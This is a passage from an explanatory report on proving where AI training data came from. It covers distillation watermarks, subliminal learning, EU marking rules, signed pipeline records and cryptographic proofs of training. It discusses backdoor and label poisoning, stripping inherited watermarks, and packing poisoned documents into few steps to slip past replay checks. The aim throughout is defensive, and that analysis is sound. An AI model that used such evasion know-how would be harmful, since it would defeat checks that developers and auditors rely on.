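| 1 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵³⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁸⁷ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

Values such as 0.14 and 0.58 are no evidence of a watermark. The trace fades because any particular run of three tokens is much rarer than any single token, so the same run seldom appears twice in the student model's training data. The student also often generates runs that never appeared there.

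TextSeal's results at first seem to contradict the bottom row. Sander and colleagues also made the favoured words depend on three preceding tokens, yet all three watermarks they tested, including SynthID-Text, left a clear trace. Their teacher, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning on 5,000 mathematics problems. They discarded wrong, incomplete and repetitive answers, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the 1,991 to 2,408 that remained for each watermark. The p-value for TextSeal was 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴ with a simpler scoring method.

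The likely explanation is that the two teams ran different tests. Pan and colleagues scored new text that the student wrote in response to unfamiliar prompts. Sander and colleagues fed the student the same reasoning it had trained on and recorded its most likely next token at each position. The second test is much easier because it checks for the learned preferences in the text where the student acquired them, but the tester needs that text and access to the student's next-token predictions. A company that suspects a rival of distilling its model might have logs of the answers it sent to a suspicious account, but it usually won't know which of them the rival used.

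A watermark of this kind can provide evidence of distillation afterwards but does not prevent it. In the TextSeal experiment, the student models improved from 64.5 per cent to between 75 and 80 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The student that learned from unmarked answers scored 75.5 per cent.

Someone who wants to hide that a student model was trained on a teacher model's text can also remove the watermark trace the student inherits. Pan and colleagues found that rewriting the training text weakened this trace, and that more targeted rewriting, or processing the student's output after training, could reduce it to the level of unmarked text. The processing after training left the student about as capable as before. In these experiments, watermarks did not robustly prevent unauthorised distillation by someone determined to hide it, but training directly on a teacher's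 answers may still leave a trace.

### Who can test a student, and what a positive result shows

Only the key holder, or someone the holder gives access to, can run these tests. The version with fresh prompts can be run through the student's ordinary public interface, but it may need a million tokens of output, or about 750,000 words. An outside auditor checking a company's accusation would have to see the key or trust the company's calculation. The auditor should also ask for the same test on models that certainly weren't trained on the teacher's text.

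A positive result shows that the student probably learned from text with that watermark, but not how the text reached the student. The developer may have queried the teacher in breach of its terms, bought the data from a supplier who did, or crawled forums where thousands of people had pasted the teacher's answers. The result also doesn't identify the documents the developer used, the permissions that came with them, or the teacher's own training data. If a newspaper's report on a flood reached the student through the teacher's output, the watermark would identify only the teacher.

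Both experiments also trained their student models entirely on watermarked text. A general corpus would contain a small amount of text from each of many models, and Pan and colleagues found that watermarks from several teachers can interfere with each other. A negative result on a large commercial model would therefore be very weak evidence that it wasn't trained on watermarked text.

### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

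Experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that developers sometimes can't judge training data by reading it, which makes it more important to know which model wrote it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments and examines when they work.

Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then gave it an unrelated task, such as continuing the sequence "378, 232, 489, 550" with more random three-digit numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tuned a student model on the remaining sequences, without mentioning cats, and asked for its favourite animal. Sometimes it answered, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o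 and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

A human reviewer would see no sign of a preference for cats in those numbers. The teacher's instruction apparently shifts its choice of digits slightly, and a student trained to imitate the digits can acquire the preference. Other researchers found that the effect disappeared when they excluded from training the digits that the teacher and student would have chosen differently.

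Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. The successful experiments on open models used LoRA, a common, low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect depended heavily on the size of the add-on, called its rank. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64, while much smaller or larger add-ons weakened or removed the effect. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Nothing transferred when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights or used Llama 3.1.

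The transfer of a preference from teacher to student also depended on using a similar system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, in training and testing. Without fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, with a system prompt that named the model as Qwen, this rose to 50 per cent. It fell to 20 per cent when the test prompt named the model as ChatGPT, and to 13 per cent when the test had no system prompt.

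Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. This is more reassuring for a developer who trains all of a model's weights on a broad mixture of text than for a small company that buys synthetic data and fine-tunes with LoRA. Because the effect depends on the prompt, the company could test its model with one system prompt, see nothing unusual, and then release it with another that brings out the behaviour. The results on open models also can't establish why OpenAI's models showed the effect so reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

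These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and none has shown a harmful trait spreading this way through a real corpus. They still give developers a reason to record which model produced each batch of synthetic data, even when it looks harmless. A watermark could supply only part of that record. It might show that a certain provider's model wrote the numbers, but not that someone had told the model to love cats. The developer would also need whoever generated the data to disclose the model version and the prompt.

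### The EU duty to mark AI output

The European Union has pushed hardest for text watermarks. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to ensure that their output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

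The Act doesn't prescribe a method. A voluntary code, published in June, offers companies a recognised way to comply, and about 190 organisations have signed it. Signatories must use at least two layers of marking, mainly signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026). When people copy text out of a chat window, only the watermark is likely to reach a crawler.

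Publishers have a separate, narrower duty to label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) notes that a news site can therefore publish a wholly AI-written article without a visible label if an editor has approved it. So a corpus builder can't rely on visible labels and has to look for the hidden mark.

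In August, Anthropic began marking text from new models with a version of SynthID-Text. It marks text worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way to limit the mark to Europe. By early December, the list of marked models in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also included many older ones. For six of them, the mark may be unreliable if the user changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. People who generate training data in bulk may well change those settings to get more varied text.

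Other large laboratories had done less when The Next Web compared them in August. Google had run SynthID-Text on Gemini since 2024 but had not introduced text marking specifically for the European rules. OpenAI marked images and audio, and said its goal was to mark every kind of content. Companies that release a model's weights face a harder problem, because whoever runs the model can leave the watermark out.

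Detection has lagged behind marking. On the day the grace period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were struggling to give people a way to check text for signs that the companies' own tools had produced it. Aaronson said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors.

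The code expects free public detectors for pictures, audio and video, but lets providers restrict access for free-form text. The exception has a security reason, since anyone with unlimited access to a detector can keep editing a text until the detector no longer flags it. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, independent researchers and similar groups, and for some businesses that must check their own Claude output. A rival developer who wants to remove Claude's writing from a billion crawled pages doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups. This is unfortunate because one argument for the marks, made by the developer Donn Felker in August, is that they help models avoid training on their own output.

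### Privacy, stigma and filtered corpora

The marks drew objections within a day of the first reports. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, defended a "right to private thoughts free of a digital trail". Anthropic replied that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. This answers the concern about the mark itself, but not about records that a provider keeps separately. The code's optional measures include logging, which IPTC notes requires a registry database.

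Signed metadata poses a greater risk to privacy than a text watermark. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker's editing software uses the optional identity extension to C2PA to attach her account name to every file she exports. She sends a clip anonymously to a press freedom group, unaware that it contains her name. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules and wants designers to guard against such cases. A developer who archives manifests as evidence of lineage should take the same care, because a collection could reveal where a photographer had been over several months.

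The investor Bill Gurley complained that if Anthropic alone could read the mark, it would become "judge, jury, and prosecutor". Anthropic responded by promising a detection service. The private preview partly fulfils that promise, but someone whose employer accuses them of using Claude may still be unable to run the test. By mid-August, Anthropic had not published rates of false positives or false negatives, and without them nobody can say how far to trust a positive result.

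Even an accurate detector can support an unfair conclusion. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) argues that a watermark reduces many kinds of AI use to whether someone used AI at all. The think tank CEPA gives the example of an analyst who spends a week on research and then asks AI to make the English sound natural. Every word of the final version may be generated by the model, even though the analyst did the thinking.

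Anthropic accepts that the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. It adds that light proofreading changes too few words to leave much of a mark. This is convincing for minor corrections, but it doesn't help the analyst, or anyone who uses Claude to translate, because Anthropic confirms that translations carry the mark. The Act doesn't require marks on standard editing, but CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that it doesn't forbid them either.

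A developer who deletes all watermarked text from a corpus would remove machine-written spam, but also a Portuguese reporter's account of a flood that a model translated into English, and prose that people writing in their second language had polished with a model. The corpus would then lean further towards native English speakers. It is probably better to store the test result with each document, along with the key and threshold used, and to decide for each use whether to exclude watermarked text. Someone studying how people write might exclude all of it, while someone who wants reliable facts about floods has less reason to.

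The developer should also run the test before any AI system cleans or rewrites the text. Rewriting can erase the original watermark, and if the rewriting model adds its own, a reporter's article and a chatbot's answer will both appear to come from that model.

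## Signing each step of data preparation

Once data is inside a developer's systems, one organisation controls every step. It can issue the signing keys, keep each version of a file, and make its software reject any item that lacks a record. Signing everything is therefore realistic here, unlike on the open web.

Guidance that NSA and its partner agencies published in May 2025 outlines how to sign data as it is prepared. The organisation first checks incoming data for malicious or inaccurate material, then signs the dataset. Whoever later changes the data signs the new version. If the organisation keeps a picture that a program has resized, cropped or flipped, it stores that picture as a new entry with a note of the change. Before a training run, it verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, it aborts the run and audits the whole database.

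The rule about new entries covers only lasting changes. It doesn't apply to the random crops that many training programs make while loading images, so a model may learn from versions that nobody stored. The NSA prefers an append-only database but accepts that an organisation may need to delete old material. After a deletion, an auditor still has the hash but can't recheck any step that used the deleted file.

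### One photograph and five records

Suppose the developer's crawler finds the photograph of the flooded street on a blog that copied it from the newspaper. One program shrinks it, a model writes a caption, a filter scores the picture and caption together, and another program shuffles the pair into a batch of 1,024. At each step, the software signs an attestation, a statement that it carried out a named operation on inputs with certain hashes and produced a certain output:

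| Step | Signed record | What an auditor can recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Hash of the downloaded file, web address, time, result of the C2PA check | The hash and the C2PA check, if the developer kept the file |
| Resizing | Hashes of the original and the 512-pixel copy, program version, settings | The copy, byte for byte, with the same program and settings |
| Captioning | Hashes of the copy and the caption, model version, prompt, settings | The hashes, but probably not the caption |
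| Filtering | Hashes of the copy and the caption, filter version, score, pass mark | The score, or something very close to it |
| Shuffling | Merkle root of all accepted pairs, random seed, batch size | The full order, including this picture's batch and position |

The input hashes in each record must match the outputs of earlier steps. If someone swaps the 512-pixel copy after the model has captioned it, the new file won't match the hash in the caption record, and the software can reject it before training.

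Signing five records for each of a billion pictures would take five billion signatures. The developer can instead group each step's records into Merkle trees of a million and sign only the roots, which takes 5,000 signatures. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) verified 179,010 signed records a second on one laptop. At that rate, checking five billion separate signatures would take less than eight hours. Storage is a bigger burden, since an auditor needs the original pictures to repeat the resizing, and a billion of them fill about 130 terabytes.

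### Inputs that nobody declared

An attestation covers only the inputs that its signer listed. Suppose the filter also reads a file of banned words that its records don't list. If an employee adds words to that file, every earlier record still verifies, although the filter would now reject some pictures it previously accepted.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how often this kind of gap matters. They replayed 38,083 saved changes from 714 public projects that use DVC, a tool that reruns a processing step only when one of its declared inputs has changed. In 3.3 per cent of the changes, DVC's rule would have kept an old result even though the code or settings behind it had changed. This happened at least once in 31 per cent of the projects. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and found a real undeclared input in 36. In 14 of those, the change had plausibly altered the result.

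One of the projects values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its maintainers corrected a line in the script that measures how fair the valuations are. They hadn't listed the script as an input, so DVC would have reused the old measurements. They added the missing scripts in August, and the researchers found no stale results in the 141 changes that followed.

The remedy takes little effort. When the researchers' software automatically listed all the code that each step imports, the share of changes with a stale result fell from 3.3 to 0.4 per cent. Better signature checks would not have helped. The researchers also built a release check that compares each record's signer, inputs, age and intended use with a policy. It stopped eight of nine faults and manipulations, while a check that mostly verified signatures stopped three. Neither check caught the undeclared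 input. Public projects may not resemble the pipelines of large AI companies, where the rate of stale results could be higher or lower.

### Steps that an auditor can't repeat

Models that caption images or rewrite text usually choose their words partly at random. A second run on the flooded street might produce "cars in deep water" instead of "a flooded road". Fixing the random seed helps, but small differences in arithmetic between chips can still change a word, and a model rented from another company may no longer exist by the time of the audit.

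The auditor can therefore confirm that the caption hasn't changed since the record was signed, but not that the model wrote it. An employee could have typed a false caption and signed the usual record. Captioning a sample again and comparing the meaning would expose wholesale replacement, but would probably miss 250 altered captions in a billion. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in their language models.

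Even steps without deliberate randomness can be hard to repeat. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on smaller computers. Liu and Tsai checked 198 popular repositories and found that none recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and processor settings, that an outsider would need to reproduce the file with certainty. They then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. After working out the missing settings, they reproduced seven exactly on one processor family and five on another. They stress that a signature on an output shows who made it, but not that it came faithfully from the signed input.

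Mukhopadhyay and Nalla had less success rerunning 40 steps from the public projects. Only three steps completed every run and gave consistent results when repeated on the same version. Four gave different results from identical inputs, and most of the others crashed or lacked a file or software package.

Special hardware can replace some of this recomputation. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that can sign a statement about the program it has loaded. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines this hardware with C2PA-style metadata and public logs, so that every change to a dataset or model produces an authenticated record. They built a prototype and tried it on two fine-tuning pipelines. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) points out that signing a statement about the loaded code doesn't prove that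 a particular operation ran, or that the output came only from its latest run. It presents EVOLVE, a software framework for proving both.

In the flooded street example, such proof would show that no employee typed the caption, as long as the hardware is secure. Spoczynski and colleagues leave physical attacks on the hardware out of scope. The model could still have captioned the picture incorrectly.

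### Checking shuffled data

Training programs usually read data in random order. An ordinary hash of a whole dataset depends on the order of its items, so it is awkward to check as the program reads them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) solves this by adding up the items' hashes.

The system turns each picture into a 64-byte hash and treats it as 32 numbers between 0 and 65,535. It adds the hashes position by position, starting again from zero after 65,535. If the first number is 40,000 for one picture and 30,000 for another, the sum is 70,000 − 65,536, or 4,464. The order of the pictures doesn't affect the result. When a picture is added to the dataset or removed from it, the system adds or subtracts that picture's hash. When a dataset combines several suppliers' pictures, the system keeps a separate total for each supplier and compares it with the total that the supplier signed.

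Gan and Ghodsi tested the system on 50,000 tiny images, each 32 pixels square, and 40,000 short texts, divided among 16 suppliers. They measured how much of the time spent loading and preparing data went on hashing and checking signatures:

| Set-up | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, batches of 32 | 41% | 76% |
| Sentry on a graphics processor, batches of 32 | 13% | 5% |
| Sentry on a graphics processor, batches of 512 | 15% | 7% |

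Storing a hash and a supplier's name with every item took 6.5 per cent more space for the images and 5 per cent more for the text. Verifying 128 suppliers' signatures took 128 milliseconds. The slowdown for a whole training run should be smaller than the figures in the table, because most of the time spent training a large model goes on calculation rather than loading data. But these datasets are tiny compared with a modern corpus, so the percentages may not apply to one.

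A more serious drawback is that the total is complete only after every item has passed through, when the model has already learned from any altered picture. Large models often read most of their data only once, so the developer might not discover an alteration until the very end of training. A developer could divide the corpus into, say, 1,000 signed portions and check each as it finishes, but could then shuffle items only within each portion.

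Sentry's sum is also short, at 64 bytes. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* describes how the company uses the same kind of hash, LtHash, to protect updates to its configuration data. In a demonstration on the cryptography site Asecuritysite, an LtHash value is 2,048 bytes long. A shorter sum has fewer numbers to match, so an attacker should find it easier to assemble a false set of items with the right total. A developer worried about deliberate forgery should probably use the longer version and measure its speed separately.

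A sum that ignores order also can't show whether someone chose the order. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with the order of its training data. Signing the random seed, as in the shuffling record above, helps address this.

### Altered labels

As Gan and Ghodsi describe it, the hash of an image covers its pixels but not its label. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) shows why labels need protection too. The experiment used about 9,600 sound recordings of vehicles at junctions in Melbourne, including about 260 of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, roughly a quarter of the trucks in the training set, and trained a small neural network on the altered data. Over three runs, the network classified an average of 95.7 per cent of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at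 87.6 per cent.

Trucks make up only 2.7 per cent of the recordings, so even a complete failure on them could barely change the average accuracy. The unchanged accuracy is still odd, because if the clean model had recognised most trucks, losing nearly all of them should have lowered it by about 2.6 percentage points. A program that labelled every recording "car" would score about 84 per cent, so the clean model may have been poor at recognising trucks, although Dahme reports that it mistook almost none of them for cars.

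The defence is mostly a proposal. Each entry in a Merkle tree would cover a recording's label as well as its sound, and every stage of the pipeline would add a quantum-resistant signature. Dahme wrote code for the tree and shows it rejecting an altered list of labels, but does not measure the signed pipeline's overhead. The design would reject labels edited after signing, but if a labelling contractor delivered false labels, the developer would sign them with the rest.

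*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a broader system, in which a gate examines signed claims before a dataset or model enters a trusted system. The claims about training would cover the data's hashes and sampling rules, the code, the software environment and the random seeds. The gate would admit the item, block it, or quarantine it for a person to examine. Tan and colleagues have not measured anything yet, but they plan to test how many attacks the gate catches, how much delay it adds and how useful its records are. Quarantine seems workable for a few hundred purchased datasets, but not for a billion unsigned pictures, because nobody could examine them one by one.

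### Tools and adoption

C2PA's guidance adapts its media manifests to datasets. If the dataset is one file, a single manifest with the file's hash protects it. If there are many files, a top-level manifest includes them as ingredients or as a plain list of addresses and hashes. Most dataset formats can't hold an embedded manifest, so it goes in a separate "sidecar" file. The guidance also recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation portions, so that others can check whether the developer picked a convenient test set. Its worked example has one file in each portion. For a billion files, a Merkle tree would be more practical than a plain list.

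Tools for signing models are further along. Sigstore is an open-source project that ties signatures to people's online identities and records them in a public log. Its *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of model-signing, an open program that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used the same format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

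A signed list of hashes can cover a dataset as well as a model, but it is hard to find a large host that routinely signs datasets this way. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wrote in *Signing ML Artifacts* (September 2025) that the method could extend to datasets "once the software components are in place". Researchers have also neglected the early stages of data preparation. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of safeguards in machine-learning systems. Among those mainly about traceability and provenance, one covered data collection, one covered cleaning and none covered labelling. Few of the 44 showed long-term use in production.

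Programmers have had signing tools for much longer, and their record suggests that voluntary signing spreads slowly. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 per cent of 5.87 billion commits, the saved changes in a software project's history. In a smaller GitHub sample, *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 33 per cent of commits. The figure fell to 9.65 per cent after the researchers excluded bots and commits made through GitHub's website, which signs them automatically.

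Automatic signing therefore seems the most promising option for datasets. *Case Study* (2025), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes a prototype built with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. When someone uploads a model, the site signs it under the uploader's identity and logs the event publicly, with no extra work for the uploader. OpenSSF suggests that sites hosting datasets could do the same.

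### Insiders with signing keys

Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's AI models. Signatures can expose an employee who alters a file after someone else has signed it, but not one who is authorized to sign the altered version.

CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. It also favours short-lived certificates over permanent keys, which attackers can steal and use for months. Neither measure stops an authorised employee from signing a false caption. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's release check reduces this risk by specifying who may sign each kind of record, so the team that built a model can't certify its own test results. But their design assumes that authorised signers report honestly and keep their keys safe.

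The developer is the hardest insider to guard against. It holds all the keys, so before a court case it could delete the flooded street from every record, rebuild the trees and sign them again. Sending each day's roots to an outside timestamping service or public log would expose the later changes, but not records that were false from the start.

### Before the first signature

All five records for the flooded-street photograph can pass verification even if the blog had removed the newspaper's manifest, cropped out the photographer's name and changed the location from Valencia to Venice. The signature at ingestion fixes what the developer says it received, and the later records show what happened to the photograph afterwards, but none of them proves anything about earlier tampering. The records may even make the blog's copy look more trustworthy than an authentic photograph that has none.

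The developer can at least make the ingestion record cover all the evidence that still exists when the file arrives: the file as received, the server's full response, any refusal to allow AI training, and the results of manifest and watermark checks.

For crawled data, the NSA recommends checking whether sources agree. A developer might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, since an attacker would then have to poison all of them. This is reasonable protection against a single hacked page, but it works less well against laundering, because 40 sites that copied the blog would all agree on Venice. The test would also reject a genuine photograph that was published only once.

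As a last resort, NSA advises organisations that can't vet crawled data to go without it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as government agencies and defence contractors, and many of them can use another company's model instead. NSA wants that company to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. A company that had crawled the blog's photograph could sign such a certificate in good faith, because it didn't know the picture was laundered.

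## Proving which data a model was trained on

Signing every file in a corpus doesn't prove that a developer trained a particular model on it. The developer could sign ten million licensed documents, train on those plus a pirate library, and show customers only the signatures for the licensed documents. The signatures cover the files and how they were prepared, but nothing ties them to the finished model, because its weights contain none of the files' hashes.

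To link a model to its training data, the developer commits to the dataset before training, usually by publishing a Merkle root. It then has to convince an outsider that the model was trained on that data. Showing that nothing else was used is harder, because a few hundred undeclared documents can influence a model even when every record about the declared ones is correct.

Early methods looked for traces of the declared data. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which the trainer saves copies of the model along the way so that a verifier can rerun parts of the training. This is impractical for large models because it requires saving and moving so many copies. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a less demanding method. A language model briefly memorises text it has just seen, so a verifier can use saved copies to estimate when it trained on each part of the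 declared data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that this can't rule out additional, undeclared data. Like an inherited watermark, it is only statistical evidence that the developer used particular data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds documents with a certain Merkle root, and that running a certain training program on those documents turns one set of weights into another. The verifier would be able to confirm both claims without seeing the documents. An honest prover can always produce a valid proof, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

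The prover first rewrites the computation as a large set of equations. Training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. For a sum of 2^20 terms (about a million), the prover and verifier go through 20 short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the prover's reply has to be consistent with its earlier claims. A prover who lied about the total will almost certainly fail one of these checks. For operations that are awkward to write as sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

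A proof of this kind shows only that the equations its designers wrote down hold. It is also computationally demanding, because the prover has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The job fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

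Researchers began with much smaller models. *zkDL* (2023) introduced a zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training that took less than a second per update for a model with ten million parameters. Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

### Linking a model to signed data without proving the training

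One way to reduce the computation is to leave the training out of the proof. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) does this in a system designed with hospitals in mind. A hospital arranges a dataset in a hash tree, combines the root with a short description, such as "cancer, female, 65+", and signs the result. A model provider fine-tunes a base model and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. For each layer, the provider multiplies the differences by pseudo-random numbers derived from secret values tied to the signed description, then adds up the products to get the layer's "binding value".

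Suppose a layer had only three weights. If fine-tuning changed them by 2, −1 and 3, and the pseudo-random numbers were 4, 5 and 1, the binding value would be 8 − 5 + 3 = 6. The proof shows that the hospital signed the description, that the provider derived the pseudo-random numbers correctly, and that both the subtraction and the binding value are right. It also ties the description to one user's question and the answer they received.

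Namazi and colleagues conclude that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the signed data, but their equations don't support this. If the provider trained on pirated text instead, and the weights changed by 1, 1 and 1, the binding value would be 10 and the proof would still verify. Under their soundness theorem, a proof counts as forged only if it relies on a description the hospital never signed, so the theorem doesn't cover a provider who has a genuine signed description but trains on something else. The equations also don't check that the model produced the answer.

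They tested the system on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on 800 biomedical questions. On a MacBook Air, generating a proof for 32 layers took 1.45 seconds and verifying it took 1.06 seconds. The paper's comparison with other systems instead gives 122 seconds for generating a proof and 1.5 seconds for verifying it, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The timings for 8, 16 and 32 layers also match those for one, two and three datasets to the hundredth of a millisecond, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

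### Proving every fine-tuning step

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) includes the training in the proof. It limits the computation needed by using LoRA, which changes only a small add-on to the model. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of a public starting model and of the training settings, along with a Merkle root for the dataset. Each entry in the tree covers one example and its source, licence and preprocessing.

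For each training step, the developer proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the declared calculation produced the new weights, within small rounding tolerances. A chain of hashes links each step to the next, and the software folds all the step proofs into one. The final proof shows that training the public starting model on some sequence of batches from that dataset, under the declared settings, produces the released model.

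This rules out undeclared data during fine-tuning, because an extra document would produce weights that don't satisfy the equations. It doesn't cover the data used to train the starting model. A verifier also has to know that the starting model is what the developer says it is, since a developer could otherwise do the forbidden training first and present the result as the starting model.

The system can also enforce quotas, for example by proving that no more than 5 per cent of the examples in one pass carried a medical tag. The developer can hide which examples it drew, but this adds about 6 per cent to the proving time. It can't hide the training method, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes is often a trade secret.

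On a server with up to four 80-gigabyte graphics processors, proving one training step took 16.8 seconds for a LoRA add-on of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for one of rank 16. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, so the rank 8 proofs would take about 14.6 hours. Anyone can check the final proof, which is about four megabytes, on a laptop in a fifth of a second. The rounding made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent.

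These timings are hard to judge because Akgül and colleagues don't give the base model's name or size. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar system, now called VeriLoRA, on open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues report that it takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, so a day of fine-tuning would need nearly three years of proving on the same hardware. The method is much too slow for training a large model from scratch, which changes all the weights over far more steps.

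Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by having the trainer prove how well the finished model predicts test texts. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the texts. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, and this time does not depend on how long training lasted. The proof covers the model's score but not its training data.

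### Replaying a random sample of steps

Liu and Sharma accept a small chance of missing a fraud in return for much greater speed. At every training step, their software records fingerprints of the batch, the weights and the optimiser's internal state, before and after the update. A hash of these records determines whether the software reruns the step and compares the results. In their main tests, it reran about one step in 100. The trainer can't limit its cheating to unchecked steps, because the choice of which steps to check depends on results already recorded.

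To fingerprint the weights quickly, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a few fixed vectors and hashes the much smaller result. A trainer could look for weight changes that don't affect this result, but Liu and Sharma prove that such changes can't be confined to a few weights, which makes them easier to catch in a replay. They also tried to alter the behaviour of a finished 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, and the system detected every altered version they reported.

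A valid certificate therefore shows that the recorded steps very probably followed the declared program on the recorded data. How probably depends on the number of dishonest steps. If a replay always exposes a dishonest step and the software replays 1 per cent of them, the chance of missing *k* such steps is 0.99 to the power of *k*:

| Dishonest steps | Chance that no replay catches any of them |
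|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

The replays would detect a trainer who secretly added the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor about 92 per cent of the time if the documents were added one per step, but only about 5 per cent of the time if they were all packed into five steps. Liu and Sharma's tests spread the alterations evenly through training, so they don't show how well the system detects concentrated ones, or whether the backdoor would still work if the documents were packed into so few steps.

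Training the largest model they tested, which had 2.02 billion parameters, took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. That overhead is low enough for routine use, but the system depends on a recording program that runs on the trainer's own machine. The security proof assumes that strong cryptography authenticates this program. For speed, the working version instead uses obfuscation, which scrambles the program so that the trainer supposedly can't copy, forge or modify it. The low overhead was therefore measured on a version without the strongest guarantee. That version may be good enough for the public leaderboard of training runs that Liu and Sharma have set up, but a company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit would have good reason to attack the obfuscation.

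### Training inside secure hardware

Trusted execution environments, the sealed-off parts of a processor, used to be too slow for training large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a method for older graphics processors that keeps only the essential parts of training in the sealed area and rechecks a random sample of the graphics processor's work. Newer graphics processors can be part of the sealed area. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the graphics processor releases its session keys only after the hardware's signed reports pass verification.

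*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this newer hardware to certify operations on large language models, including pretraining and fine-tuning. It runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100. The signed result records which program ran and the hashes of its inputs and output. Because the machine's owner could swap files on an ordinary disk during training, the system hashes each record as the program reads it and, like Sentry, combines the hashes so that their order doesn't matter. This added less than 11 per cent overhead to common operations.

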